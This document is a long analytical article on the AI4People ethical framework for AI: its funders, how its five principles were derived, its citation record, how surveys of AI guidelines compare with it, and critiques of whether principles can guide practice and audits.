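# The AI4People Ethical Framework: Citations, Academic Reception and Influence

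## The AI4People framework and its citation record

The AI4People framework is a set of five ethical principles and 20 policy recommendations for artificial intelligence (AI). Floridi, Cowls and colleagues published it in November 2018 as *AI4People—An Ethical Framework for a Good AI Society*, an open-access article in the journal *Minds and Machines*. Four of the principles (beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice) come from medical ethics, and Floridi, Cowls and colleagues added the fifth, explicability.

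By 2018, governments, companies and research groups had published several lists of ethical principles for AI. The AI4People article combined six of them and has become one of the most cited works in AI ethics. Some commentators credit it with shaping later research and European policy, while others think it is cited mainly as a convenient reference for values that were already in circulation.

### The initiative and its funders

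AI4People began as a project of Atomium–EISMD (the European Institute for Science, Media and Democracy), a Brussels think tank. Atomium–EISMD launched it at the European Parliament in February 2018, although an impact case study for the REF, the UK's national research assessment, says it was established in June 2017. A scientific committee of 12 experts carried out the project. Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information then at the Oxford Internet Institute, chaired the committee, and Josh Cowls served as rapporteur, bringing the number of authors to 13. Most held posts at universities or research institutes. Monica Beltrametti worked for the internet company Naver, Francesca Rossi for IBM Research (alongside a post at Padua) and Patrice Chazerand for the technology trade association Digital Europe.

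In their acknowledgements, Floridi and colleagues credit the "generous support" of Atomium and thank the project's partners for feedback, but don't name any company or amount. Floridi also had a grant from a British public research council. Atomium-EISMD names the partners elsewhere, listing Audi, Elsevier, Facebook, Fujitsu, Google, Intesa SanPaolo, Johnson & Johnson and Microsoft as founding members. In another account, it credits itself and these members with the initial support for AI4People.

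Corporate influence is hard to detect in the text itself. The AI4People paper lists "heavy-handed or misconceived regulation" among the things that could lead a society to underuse AI, a worry that technology firms share. But it also recommends a new EU oversight agency and compulsory liability insurance for some classes of AI product, which few firms would have requested. The authors state that they alone are responsible for the contents.

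### How the authors made the framework

The authors did not want to write yet another list from scratch. They took six existing documents and looked for what these had in common:

- the Asilomar AI Principles, which the Future of Life Institute developed with the attendees of a conference in January 2017;
- the Montréal Declaration for Responsible AI, a University of Montréal project, in the version public on 1 May 2018;
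- the General Principles in the second version of *Ethically Aligned Design* (December 2017), a document of the engineering association IEEE with 250 contributors;
- a statement of March 2018 by the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission;
- five principles for an AI code that a UK House of Lords committee proposed in April 2018; and
- the Tenets of the Partnership on AI, a body that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups.

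From these they counted 47 principles, though the figure depends on what they chose to include. They dropped five of Asilomar's 23 principles that concern the conduct of research, and kept only three of the Partnership's eight tenets because the others deal partly with the organisation's internal aims. Asilomar therefore supplies 18 of the 47, more than a third. This imbalance would matter if they had ranked values by how often they occur, but they claim instead that five headings cover the meaning of all 47.

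Four of the headings came from principlism, an approach in medical ethics based on beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice. Floridi had argued in earlier work that bioethics is the branch of applied ethics closest to digital ethics. He and his co-authors compared the six documents with these four principles and found a good fit, but concluded that something was still missing. Because the categories did not come from the documents alone, another team starting from human rights law, for instance, might have sorted the same 47 items differently and found an equally good fit. Readers cannot check the sorting from the article, which has no table assigning each item to a heading. For the selection and method, the article refers to a companion paper that was then still forthcoming.

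The five principles are also older than the article. Cowls and Floridi (2018) had introduced a set of five that June in *Prolegomena to a White Paper on an Ethical Framework*, and a footnote in the November article confirms that its analysis of opportunities, benefits and principles also appears there. According to the article, the full committee's joint contribution was the list of recommendations. The citations counted below may therefore refer to either the analysis or the recommendations.

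### The five principles and the recommendations

Beneficence means that AI should promote the well-being of people and the planet and preserve human dignity. The AI4People paper describes it as the easiest of the principles to spot, usually at the top of each list of principles.

Non-maleficence means preventing harm, whether from human intent or from the unpredicted behaviour of machines. AI4People includes privacy, security and "capability caution" under this principle, the last following Asilomar's call for care about the upper limits of future AI.

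Autonomy means that people keep the power to choose which decisions to hand over to a machine and to take them back. AI4People gives the example of a pilot who switches off the autopilot. Four of the six documents state this principle explicitly.

In the article, justice means using AI to correct past wrongs such as unfair discrimination, sharing the benefits of AI, and preventing new harms such as damage to existing social structures.

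Explicability combines intelligibility (how does the system work?) with accountability (who is responsible for how it works?). "AI4People" introduces it with a medical analogy. In medicine, it is usually clear who is the doctor and who is the patient. With AI, a small group of people designs systems that affect nearly everyone else, and the same person may be in either position depending on the circumstances. People who cannot find out how a system works or who answers for it will struggle to judge whether it does good or harm, make an informed choice about delegating to it, or hold anyone liable when it fails. Explicability is therefore partly a condition for applying the other four principles.

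The AI4People paper states that all the documents it analysed refer to this need, and it quotes their terms: "transparency" in Asilomar, "accountability" in the European Group's statement, both words in the IEEE document, "intelligibility" in the Lords report, and "understandable and interpretable" for the Partnership. It gives no term for Montréal. The words are not synonyms, since a company can publish how a system works without anyone accepting responsibility for it.

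The 20 recommendations are mainly for European and national policy makers and fall into four groups. Three are things to assess, such as whether civil courts can redress harm caused by AI systems. Eight are things to develop, including auditing mechanisms, a redress process and an EU oversight agency modelled on the European Medicines Agency. Six are things to encourage with financial incentives, including research across disciplines and special zones for testing AI under lighter rules. The last three are things to support: professional codes of conduct, the capacity of company boards to take responsibility for ethics, and education.

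### How often scholars cite the article

In August 2026, the research portal of the Technical University of Munich, where co-author Christoph Luetge works, listed 3,188 citations for Floridi and colleagues' paper, or roughly 410 a year since publication. The count comes from Scopus, a large commercial index of scholarly literature. The portal separately lists a 2021 reprint by Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, *An Ethical Framework for a Good AI Society*, a chapter in a philosophy book series, which had 119 citations in May 2026. Adding the two counts would slightly overstate the number of citing works if some cite both versions.

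Tararina, Gorshkova and colleagues (2026) found in *Ethical and social dynamics in artificial intelligence and society* that articles from 2020 on the ethics and social effects of AI averaged 51 Scopus citations by March 2025. The AI4People article has more than sixty times that average. It is over a year older than any article in that group, and its citations were counted 17 months later, but these differences explain only a small part of the gap.

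Other counts for the same article are lower. The AI4People Institute, the non-profit organisation that grew out of the project, reports about 2,517 citations according to Springer, the publisher, and 956 according to Scopus, along with about 261,000 page views and downloads. It does not date these figures. The Scopus figure is less than a third of the one in Munich, and two current readings of the same record should not differ that much. The most likely explanation is that the number on the institute's website is out of date, though an incomplete record is also possible.

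Citation counts normally differ between databases. A database registers a citation only if it indexes the citing work and matches the reference to the right record. The commercial databases Scopus and Web of Science each cover a different selection of journals. Open databases such as OpenAlex gather records from many sources, which widens their coverage but also brings in duplicates and faulty matches. New citations also take longer to appear in some databases than in others.

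The study by Tararina and colleagues gives an idea of the size of the effect. They ran one query in both commercial databases on the same day, for articles and reviews from 2020 to 2025 that combined terms for AI or chatbots with terms for ethics, morals or social impact. The articles in Scopus averaged 13.92 citations and those in Web of Science 10.3. Part of the difference arises because the two sets of articles are not identical, but the pattern also holds for individual authors. Floridi had 26 articles with 1,974 citations in the Scopus set, and 24 articles with 1,427 citations in the other. Two extra articles could hardly explain a surplus of 38 per cent. (The 2018 article is too old to be in either set.)

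For this reason, the AI4People figure cannot be compared directly with those for the field's other standard references. The closest rival is *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (2019), a survey of principle sets by Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena. Vayena also co-wrote the AI4People article. The Rankless profile *Anna Jobin* listed 2,359 citations for the survey in June 2026, and another 261 on a duplicate record. Rankless takes its data from OpenAlex and warns of incomplete records and delayed updates. The gap between 3,188 citations for the AI4People article and 2,359 for the survey may partly reflect differences between the sources of the two counts, so it does not establish that the AI4People article is ahead.

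### Its place in maps of the field

Bibliometric studies, which analyse publications statistically, avoid this problem by using a single database. In *Charting the Landscape of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, Qiu, Cheng and Huang (2025) searched the Web of Science Core Collection for English-language articles from 2015 to 2025 with both "artificial intelligen*" and "ethic*" in the title, abstract or keywords. They found 6,084 articles and mapped co-citation among the works these articles cited. Two works are co-cited when a third cites both, so frequent co-citation suggests that scholars consider them related.

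In this analysis, the AI4People article has a citation burst, a period of unusually fast growth in citations, from 2020 to 2023. The end of the burst means only that the article no longer stood out in a literature that had grown quickly and, after 2022, had turned partly to generative AI, not that scholars stopped citing it. Qiu and colleagues name Jobin's survey and a 2021 paper by Bender and co-authors as examples of the most cited and most central documents, but give no separate citation total for the AI4People article.

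In the corpus's citation totals by author, Floridi comes first with 479, ahead of Jobin with 337, the philosopher Nick Bostrom with 245 and, in sixth place, Thilo Hagendorff with 206. Hagendorff's *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2020) critically evaluates AI guidelines. These totals can be compared because they come from the same corpus, but they count citations by author, and Floridi's covers many publications, whereas nearly all of Jobin's citations go to a single survey. That survey quite possibly has more citations in this corpus than the AI4People article, even though Floridi has more than Jobin.

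The study also contains errors. It attributes 479 citations to the EU's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* and names Floridi as the leader of that document, then gives the same guidelines 256 citations a paragraph later. An expert group that the European Commission set up in 2018 wrote the guidelines, and 479 is Floridi's total as an author. The description of the document map is also inconsistent, since 292 documents at the stated density would have about 306 links between them, not the 5,307 reported. The burst is plausible given the article's overall citation count, but it would be unwise to base a precise ranking on this study.

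### Background citation and use

The AI4People Institute takes its citation and download figures as proof that scholars and policy makers use the article as a reference. This is reasonable for scholars, but the figures do not establish use by policy makers, because Scopus indexes mostly academic literature and download counts do not show who read the file or why. Even within academic work, a study that builds on the framework, a critique that rejects it and a sentence that lists it among ten other references all count equally as citations.

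It helps to separate background citations, which mention a work in passing, from citations of work that the paper's method or argument depends on. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether anything else in the paper would have to change if the reference were deleted.

*AI Ethics* (Khan, Akbar and colleagues, 2022) is a clear example of the first kind. It reports a survey of 99 AI practitioners and lawmakers in 20 countries about which ethical principles matter and what makes them hard to apply. A review of related work near the end summarises the AI4People framework, with its five principles and 20 recommendations, in one paragraph between those on two other frameworks. The survey does not depend on this summary, since Khan and colleagues took the 21 principles they asked about from their own earlier literature review.

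Beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice are all among the 21 principles, while the content of explicability is spread over several entries, including transparency, explainability, interpretability and accountability. Some of the studies in the earlier review may have taken their vocabulary from the AI4People article. Citation counts can miss this kind of indirect influence, so they can understate an article's influence as well as exaggerate it. The studies may instead have taken their vocabulary from medical ethics or other sets of principles.

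In November 2021, Edinburgh Law School (2021) announced 23 principles for AI in legal services, which are closer to real use. The expert group behind them worked within AI4People and adapted ethical guidance to one industry, building on the earlier work with Atomium. Its chair, Burkhard Schafer, was one of the 2018 article's 13 authors, so the principles are evidence that the project continued, but not that outsiders had taken up the framework.

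## Whether surveys of AI guidelines confirm the five principles

Luciano Floridi and Josh Cowls argue that the five principles capture what the leading principle sets have in common. If they are right, surveys of many more principle sets should find the same five values in most of them. Several surveys report convergence, meaning that separately issued sets name largely the same values, but the most common values don't quite match the five. Some scholars also doubt that using the same word, such as "fairness", means that the sets agree.

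Floridi and Cowls (2019), in *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*, tabulate which of the five principles appear in each of the six principle sets behind the 2018 article. Four of the sets contain all five, the Partnership on AI's tenets contain four, and the IEEE's list contains three. Floridi and Cowls chose these six because each was recent, dealt with AI's effects on society as a whole, and came from a reputable organisation of at least national scope.

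The table also includes three newer sets: AI4People's own, the guidelines of the EU expert group, and the 2019 AI recommendation of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. All three contain all five principles, but this is a weak test. The first set is the framework itself. Floridi belonged to the EU expert group, and he and Cowls write that its guidelines largely adopted the framework and then influenced the OECD. If they are right, the EU and OECD matches are weaker evidence for the principles.

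Sorting the principles under five headings also involved judgement. Autonomy has its own heading although it is a principle in only four of the six original sets, while privacy, a principle in five, is placed under non-maleficence. The 2018 article matches explicability to "accountability" in the European Group's statement, while the 2019 paper matches it to "transparency". Explicability covers both, but it is so broad that almost any document will contain something that matches it.

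### How the larger surveys worked

In *Artificial Intelligence*, the preprint of their survey of AI guidelines, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) searched much more widely. They went through four web pages that collect links to guidelines, checked up to 200 Google results for each of six search phrases, and followed the references in the documents they found. They added new documents by hand until 23 April 2019 and ended with 84. Companies issued 19 of these and government agencies issued 18.

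One researcher labelled every relevant passage, which produced 3,457 labels, of which 1,180 concerned ethical principles. Two researchers then grouped the labels into 11 values. Five of these (transparency, justice, non-maleficence, responsibility and privacy) appear in more than half of the 84 documents, though none appears in all of them. The other six (beneficence, autonomy, trust, dignity, solidarity and sustainability) appear in fewer than half. The five values that Jobin and colleagues found most often only partly match the five AI4People principles. Justice and non-maleficence are on both lists, and transparency and responsibility together roughly make up explicability. Privacy is a separate item only on Jobin and colleagues' list, and the remaining AI4People principles, beneficence and autonomy, are among the six less common values.

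Hagendorff (2020), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, looked more closely at a smaller group of 22 guidelines. He searched six databases and search engines, read the first 25 results for each search phrase, and checked the non-profit AlgorithmWatch's inventory for any he had missed. He left out documents more than five years old, most company policies and most documents about a single country. He made exceptions for the EU, the United States and China as the largest AI powers, and for well-known company lists such as Google's.

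Hagendorff then recorded which of 22 issues each document covered. An issue counted only if a document discussed it in at least a paragraph, unless the document was very short. Privacy and fairness were the most common, covered by 18 documents each.

Hagendorff classes the AI4People article as a meta-analysis and finds 14 of his 22 issues in it, against an average of 10. Only the IEEE's 2019 edition of *Ethically Aligned Design* covers more than AI4People, with 18, and the IEEE's 2016 draft also covers 14. The AI4People article is much shorter than either, at about 8,600 words, against 41,000 for the draft and 108,000 for the later edition. These counts show that the article is broad, but they don't necessarily support the five principles, because Hagendorff's issues include research funding, public education about AI and certification of products, which have more to do with policy recommendations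 than with ethical values.

### The two counts compared

Neither survey used the AI4People headings, so the table matches the surveys' categories to the five principles. It follows the definitions in the 2018 article, which places privacy under non-maleficence, and dignity and the good of the planet under beneficence.

| AI4People principle | Jobin and colleagues, 84 documents | Hagendorff, 22 documents |
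|---|---|---|
| Beneficence | Beneficence 41 (49%); sustainability 14 (17%); dignity 13 (15%) | Common good, sustainability and well-being 16 (73%) |
| Non-maleficence | Non-maleficence 60 (71%); privacy 47 (56%) | Safety and cybersecurity 16 (73%); privacy 18 (82%) |
| Autonomy | Freedom and autonomy 34 (40%) | Human autonomy 7 (32%); human oversight, control and auditing 12 (55%) |
| Justice | Justice and fairness 68 (81%); solidarity 6 (7%) | Fairness, non-discrimination and justice 18 (82%); solidarity and inclusion 11 (50%) |
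| Explicability | Transparency 73 (87%); responsibility 60 (71%) | Transparency 16 (73%); explainability 10 (45%); accountability 17 (77%) |

Justice and non-maleficence pass easily in both surveys, even without counting privacy or solidarity. Explicability is harder to judge because it combines intelligibility and accountability. In the larger survey, transparency and responsibility must appear together in at least 49 of the 84 documents, a clear majority, because their separate counts add up to 133. In Hagendorff's sample, transparency and accountability must appear together in at least 11 of the 22 documents. But if intelligibility means that people can understand how a system works, "explainability" is a closer match than transparency, and at most 10 of the 22 documents can contain both explainability and accountability.

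Beneficence appears in a majority of the documents in Hagendorff's survey but falls two short of a majority in the survey by Jobin and colleagues, probably because the surveys use different categories. Hagendorff has a single category for the common good, sustainability and well-being, while Jobin and colleagues count sustainability and dignity separately from beneficence. AI4People's broader definition of beneficence includes both, so it would also reach a majority in the second survey if at least two of the documents that mention sustainability or dignity were not already counted under beneficence. The published totals don't show whether this is so, but it seems likely.

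Fewer than half of the guidelines in each survey mention autonomy, but this result also depends on the definition. In AI4People, autonomy concerns people's control over what they delegate to machines. This is close to human oversight, which 12 of Hagendorff's 22 guidelines discuss. Jobin and colleagues have no category for oversight and treat it as a means to other values, such as transparency and the prevention of harm. AI4People's idea of autonomy therefore has more support than the word "autonomy", though Hagendorff's oversight category also includes auditing, which is separate.

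These counts test whether most documents name each principle. Floridi and Cowls also claim that the five headings leave nothing out. The larger survey mostly supports this, since ten of its 11 values fit somewhere in the table. The exception is trust, which 28 documents mention, but it is arguably a result of following the other principles rather than a principle itself, and one of the guidelines warns against trusting AI too much. However, the fact that the five headings cover most of these values does not show that they are the five values the documents name most often.

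### Shared documents and authors

The surveys are not independent tests of the framework. Jobin and colleagues analysed 84 documents, including all six of AI4People's source documents and the AI4People article itself. Effy Vayena also co-wrote both the survey and the article.

The shared documents have a small effect because they make up only seven of the 84, or 8%. Even if all seven mentioned justice and non-maleficence, these values would still appear in 79% and 69% of the other 77. Autonomy would remain below half even if none of the seven mentioned it. Only beneficence is close enough to half for the overlap to matter, appearing in between 44% and 53% of the 77. The lower end is more likely, since Floridi and Cowls find beneficence in all seven.

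The survey's supplement also lists the "Action Points" as the part of the AI4People article that the researchers used. These are the 20 recommendations, not the five principles, so the survey may not have counted the principles as AI4People states them.

Hagendorff's sample has only 22 documents, so each one affects the results more. Four are annual reports from one American research institute, AI Now. Six overlap with AI4People or its sources: AI4People itself, Asilomar, Montréal, the Partnership on AI and two other editions of the IEEE document. Hagendorff excluded the House of Lords report because it was national. The main results also hold here without the six overlapping documents, since well-being and the common good would still appear in at least 10 of the remaining 16, and autonomy in at most seven.

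Vayena's involvement in both the framework and the survey does not seem to have tilted the survey towards the framework, since it arrived at a different list. Their shared background in medical ethics may matter more. The survey team worked at a health ethics laboratory in Zurich and drew on the ethical literature when grouping their labels. They placed passages about "benefits", "well-being" and "social good" under beneficence, whether or not the documents used that word. The survey therefore shows how often guidelines express such ideas, but it can't show that their drafters thought in terms of principlism.

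### Larger and later surveys

In *Worldwide AI ethics*, Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues (2023) more than doubled the sample, to 200 documents from 37 countries. They combined AlgorithmWatch's inventory with a second collection and searched the web for more. They started with the principles from earlier surveys and revised the list as they read, ending with 17. These include some that the earlier surveys had not listed separately, such as truthfulness, children's rights and intellectual property. Unlike the earlier teams, they released their dataset, so others can check their classifications.

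The most common principles are again transparency, justice, accountability and privacy, along with a group covering reliability, safety, security and trustworthiness, at 78%. This supports the AI4People principles of justice, explicability and (through safety and privacy) non-maleficence. Support for the other two, beneficence and autonomy, is weaker. In American documents, a group covering freedom, autonomy and democratic values reaches 38%, and beneficence and non-maleficence together reach 34%. In British documents, neither group is in the top seven.

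Corrêa and colleagues merged beneficence with non-maleficence, so their survey cannot test AI4People's view that doing good and avoiding harm are separate principles. They also counted safety in another category, so a guideline that covers accident prevention at length might add nothing to the merged group.

The leading values also changed over time. In 2014 fairness, reliability and dignity came first, and transparency was not among the top ten. Accountability led in 2017 and transparency in 2018. Nearly two-thirds of the documents date from 2017 to 2019, the period from which AI4People drew most of its sources. Agreement among documents from those years may partly reflect what people were worried about at the time.

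The strongest support for the five principles comes from Jessica Fjeld and co-authors' study of 36 documents. According to the summary by Corrêa and colleagues, fairness appeared in all 36, accountability in 97%, transparency and explainability in 94%, and safety in 81%. Human control of technology and the promotion of human values each appeared in 69%. A longer version of *Worldwide AI Ethics* (2024) explains that the promotion of human values includes human flourishing and the use of AI to benefit society, which is close to beneficence. Human control is close to autonomy as AI4People defines it. On this reading, each of the five principles has a match in more than two-thirds of the documents. However, the sample was small and, like AI4People's, consisted of prominent texts.

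Other reviews favour the shorter list. *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025) reports that Franzke (2022) examined 70 guidelines and found that transparency, privacy and accountability dominated. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists the AI4People principles alongside Jobin's five, then uses the four values it describes as having survived into legislation: fairness, transparency, accountability and privacy. Neither Franzke's three dominant principles nor these four values include beneficence or autonomy.

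*Model Cards Revisited* (2025) analyses AI guidelines together with model cards, the documents in which developers describe their models, and groups their contents under four principles, which are reliability, transparency, empowerment and beneficence. Justice is not a main heading. The study is weak evidence of how common each value is, because it also covers technical documentation, but it shows that researchers can sort similar material into quite different sets of principles.

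A survey of newer documents is not necessarily a more independent test of the five principles. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) covers 13 documents that major supranational bodies published between January 2018 and August 2025. Eight come from EU bodies, including four from the EU expert group. If that group adopted much of the AI4People framework, as Floridi and Cowls believe, its documents can't independently confirm the framework.

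Later papers sometimes overlook these differences. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) says the five principles distil the themes that Jobin and colleagues found in 84 documents, but Floridi and Cowls used six documents, and the principles were published before the survey. *Ethics Testing* (2026), a paper on finding harms in generative AI, defines ethics by all 17 of Corrêa's principles, on the grounds that the list is comprehensive. A longer list is clearly more useful than five broad headings to a tester who needs specific things to check.

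### What the shared words leave open

Counting how often documents mention a value does not show whether the people who wrote them want the same thing. Jobin and colleagues describe documents that differ in their interpretation of a principle, the reasons they give for its importance, the issues and people it applies to, and how it should be put into practice.

Beneficence is an example of the first and third of these. Most documents that call for AI to do good don't define "good". Some mean human flourishing and others economic prosperity. Companies tend to stress benefits for their customers, while other documents speak of humanity, the planet or "all sentient creatures". In a count, all of these documents add to the support for the same principle.

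The documents differ on why transparency matters and how to achieve it. Many recommend it as a way to reduce harm, others for legal reasons or to build trust. Depending on the document, an organisation should disclose its source code, its use of data, the limits of its system or its investments in AI. Data protection offices and non-profits mostly propose audits, whereas companies mostly suggest technical solutions. The documents also disagree about who is responsible for what an AI system does. They name developers, designers, institutions or whole industries, and some raise the possibility of holding the AI itself accountable. This disagreement directly affects explicability, since accountability is half of that principle.

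Corrêa and colleagues found similar differences in their larger sample. The Internet Society, a non-profit, links fairness to economic opportunities for all in a policy paper, while under a New Zealand set of principles, AI systems should not unjustly harm people. A company could avoid unjustly harming people without doing anything to create economic opportunities. On transparency, the Chinese company Tencent calls for audits of algorithms in its framework, while the consultancy PwC says in a guide that people must be able to look inside a system and receive explanations suited to their role.

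Floridi and Cowls accept part of this objection. They note that each principle is contested and that similar terms often mean different things, and they advise caution about the convergence they found. General principles are also arguably supposed to leave room for interpretation. Corrêa and colleagues cite Seger (2022), who defends principles as a useful starting point that allows each culture to bring its own context to making rules.

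This is a fair defence of having principles, but it weakens the case for convergence. If groups can endorse "justice" while disagreeing about what it requires, their agreement is little evidence of what they would accept in a particular case. Some of the demands also conflict, and a list of five or eleven principles does not settle which should give way. Jobin and colleagues give the example of larger and more diverse datasets, which may reduce bias but are hard to reconcile with giving individuals more control over their data.

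### Missing regions and languages

The surveys also leave out much of the world. The United States and the United Kingdom account for 34 of Jobin's 84 documents. None comes from China, and Africa and South America are represented only through international organisations. Jobin's team read documents in English, German, French, Italian and Greek, and acknowledge that their results may lean towards English sources. Hagendorff considered only guidelines in English and admits a similar bias, although he included the *Beijing AI Principles*. Floridi and Cowls acknowledge that all six of their sets of principles came from Western democracies or from initiatives with a global scope.

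Corrêa and colleagues reviewed 200 documents, but their sample is also geographically uneven, with 58 documents from the United States, 11 from China, seven from Latin America, and one each from India and Africa. They read Portuguese and Spanish as well as English, French and German, but no Asian or African language. Of the 167 documents in their main source, AlgorithmWatch's inventory, only two came from southern Africa and southern Asia, and none from Latin America. They warn against concluding that people in these regions are not debating AI ethics. At the time, 17 of the 55 member states of the African Union had laws on data protection and privacy, which a search for "AI guidelines" would miss.

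These gaps could change the result for the five principles. In the Asian documents, the merged group of beneficence and non-maleficence reaches 74%, more than twice its share in American documents, and ranks fifth, ahead of accountability at 70%. The Asian sample is small and mostly East Asian, so the difference may not hold up, but it suggests beneficence might score higher in a survey with wider coverage.

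Such a survey would still have to distinguish independent agreement from borrowing. *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics?*, a study of Chinese academic writing, found 110 publications that referred to guidelines. More than half cited EU texts, and 40 cited the EU expert group's guidelines, compared with 28 that cited Chinese government documents. If Chinese authors later write principles that resemble the European ones, they may have reached them independently or learned them from texts they had read.

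## Whether the five principles can guide practice and audits

Several critics think the five principles give developers little help in deciding what to build, test and record. Luciano Floridi and others have tried to make the principles usable by sorting practical tools under each one and by developing ethics-based auditing, a structured check of whether an AI system, or the organisation behind it, acts in line with stated ethical principles.

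### What medicine has and AI development lacks

In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) accepts that AI guidelines resemble the principles of medical ethics, citing the AI4People article. But he argues that principlism works in medicine because of four conditions that AI development doesn't meet.

Medicine has a common aim that AI development lacks. Doctors and patients both want the patient to be well, and doctors have a fiduciary duty to put the patient's interests first. AI development has no equivalent of the patient. Developers, users and the people affected may want different things, and companies owe their main duties to shareholders, so balancing one principle against another becomes a contest between interests.

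Medicine also has a long professional history. Doctors have revised their standards after serious failures, as with the Nuremberg Code of 1947, which followed Nazi experiments on people. AI developers come from many disciplines and may never see the harm their design choices cause, so they have no comparable account of what a good developer does.

Mittelstadt's next condition is a set of proven methods for turning principles into practice. Doctors rarely apply the principles directly. They follow institutional policies and precedents, which ethics committees and professional boards have tested over time. An AI team that starts from "fairness" has to choose a more specific norm and then a technical requirement, and justify each choice separately, because agreement on the general principle doesn't guarantee agreement on the details.

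The last condition is accountability. A negligent doctor can face a malpractice claim or lose the licence to practise. A software engineer expelled from a professional body can usually go on working, since few places require a licence for the work.

Mittelstadt anticipates the reply that medicine isn't so different, as hospitals have budgets and private companies develop many new treatments. He answers that strict regulation protects patients from these pressures. This is convincing, but it makes his objection to the principles depend heavily on regulation, which can change. He says that a principled approach could count as a success if it led to regulation with clear fiduciary duties towards users and the people whose data a system processes. He also recommends independent ethical audits and licences for developers of high-risk systems.

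AI4People's recommendations already cover some of what Mittelstadt finds missing, including auditing mechanisms (the sixth recommendation) and an oversight agency. His objection is therefore stronger against the five principles alone than against the whole framework. However, recommending an oversight agency does not create one, and even a well-run agency would not give companies and the public a common aim.

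### Whether AI has to be explicable

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, objects to one of the five principles, explicability. He thinks its purpose is to keep humans in control, since someone who knows the reasons for an algorithm's output can accept, challenge or overrule it.

Robbins argues that the need for an explanation depends on the decision, whoever or whatever makes it. A parent will demand a reason when a child hits her brother, but not when she starts to dance. Similarly, he sees no need to explain the output of a system that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest, though a strict rule of explicability would forbid its use. The system was 93% accurate, against 73% for human operators, and about 30 seconds faster.

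AI4People largely avoids this problem because its recommendation on explicability concerns "socially significant decisions". Robbins answers that a principle limited in this way is about decisions rather than AI. He may be right, but his objection affects how the principle is worded more than what a company has to do.

His other argument is harder to answer, because it concerns high-risk decisions. Suppose a bank decides on loans with machine learning, in which software learns patterns from past data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote:

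1. Rejecting an application can seriously harm the applicant, so the bank must be able to explain it.
2. An explanation gives the bank's staff control only if they can tell acceptable reasons from unacceptable ones. Debt relative to income is an acceptable reason, while the applicant's height is not.
3. To tell them apart, the staff must already know which considerations are acceptable.
4. If they know this, the bank can write those considerations into an ordinary program with explicit rules.
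5. The bank therefore doesn't need machine learning.

Robbins calls this a catch-22. Machine learning is either inexplicable, and so unacceptable for the decision, or explicable and redundant.

The weak point is the fourth step. A bank may know that income, debt and savings are acceptable considerations without knowing how to weigh and combine them to predict repayment. Machine learning can estimate this from past loans. Staff may also recognise a bad reason that nobody had thought to forbid. An explanation can therefore be useful without making the software redundant. But Robbins is right that a list of considerations may not be enough, because an algorithm could reject someone for an acceptable reason, such as debt, and still give it far too much weight.

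Robbins's account of explicability is also narrower than AI4People's. He asks what the bank's staff need, whereas AI4People says individuals should be able to obtain an explanation. A rejected applicant who learns that the bank had the wrong income figure can ask for a correction, even if she knows nothing about lending. Robbins acknowledges that explanations can help people contest decisions, but treats this as a separate goal. He also says little about accountability, the other half of explicability, which a bank can provide even for a system that nobody can fully explain by making a named manager responsible for it.

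In *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, Buijsman (2026) takes a position between the two. He criticises the view that an opaque system is acceptable as long as it is accurate, because what matters is the decision people make with its help. In one experiment he cites, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates. Those with an 85% accurate system did worse and put in less effort than those with a 75% accurate one. In another, participants judging whether hotel reviews were deceptive were right 55.5% of the time without AI and 53.9% with help from an 86% accurate system, because they mostly kept their own answers when the system disagreed.

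These results show that accuracy isn't enough, but they don't show that explanations would solve the problem. Buijsman concedes that current explanations usually fall short. He proposes that people should be able to explain the final decision, even if an opaque system supported them, and should do more than check its outputs. This keeps Robbins's point about decisions and still allows machine learning. The bank could, for example, use it to pick out applications that need a closer look, and leave the decision to a loan officer who can give reasons for it.

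### Whether guidelines change decisions

Hagendorff argues that guidelines most often don't affect the decisions of people in AI. His most direct evidence is a 2018 experiment by McNamara and co-authors with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. The participants considered 11 scenarios on matters such as user data, code quality and honesty towards customers. Some saw the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body, and others did not. Seeing the code made no statistically significant difference to the answers to any scenario, among either students or professionals.

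The experiment cannot establish Hagendorff's conclusion that such codes have almost no effect. A study of 168 people can miss small effects. The ACM code covers computing in general, and participants saw it before answering hypothetical questions, which is quite different from working in a company that enforces it.

He also compares the aims of guidelines with conditions in the field. Guidelines call for gender diversity, for instance, but in the data he cites, about 80% of the professors at leading universities are men. The field has not met this aim, but guidelines may still have had some effect, since conditions might have been worse without them.

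Mittelstadt cites broader evidence from a meta-analysis of research on unethical behaviour at work. It found that merely having a code has no discernible effect, but that codes do have an effect when organisations make them part of their culture and actively enforce them. This supports Hagendorff's doubts about published lists of principles, but also gives some reason to think that audits could help if bad results have consequences.

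Munn (2022), in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, calls AI principles meaningless, isolated and toothless. Mittelstadt and Hagendorff had already made most of this case, but Munn puts more emphasis on education, which he says largely ignores ethics. The natural response is to teach ethics, which AI4People also recommends. Until that happens, many developers will encounter the principles without training in how to apply them.

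### Tools for each principle

The most direct attempt to make the five principles usable is a typology in *From What to How* (Morley, Floridi and colleagues, 2019). It is a grid with the five principles as rows and seven stages of development as columns: business case, design, training data, building, testing, deployment and monitoring. A developer can look up a principle and a stage to find suitable tools.

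To fill the grid, they searched Scopus, PhilPapers, Google and a preprint server, and followed new results until mid-July 2019. They checked whether over 1,000 results were relevant, actionable for developers and applicable across industries, and reviewed 425 sources. They also translated each principle into more concrete requirements, following the EU expert group's guidelines. Autonomy, for example, became human oversight and informed choice by users. The 425 sources include theoretical work, so not all of them are tools. *The Third Moment of AI Ethics* (2025) puts the number of tools and methods in the typology at 106.

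The tools are spread unevenly across the principles and the stages of development. Explicability at the testing stage has the most, largely statistical methods that try to explain a model's output after the fact. Non-maleficence has tools at every stage, including ways to assess privacy risks during design and to make a model resist deliberate attacks. Nearly all the tools for beneficence are for the planning stages, so developers have few ways to check whether a finished system does any good.

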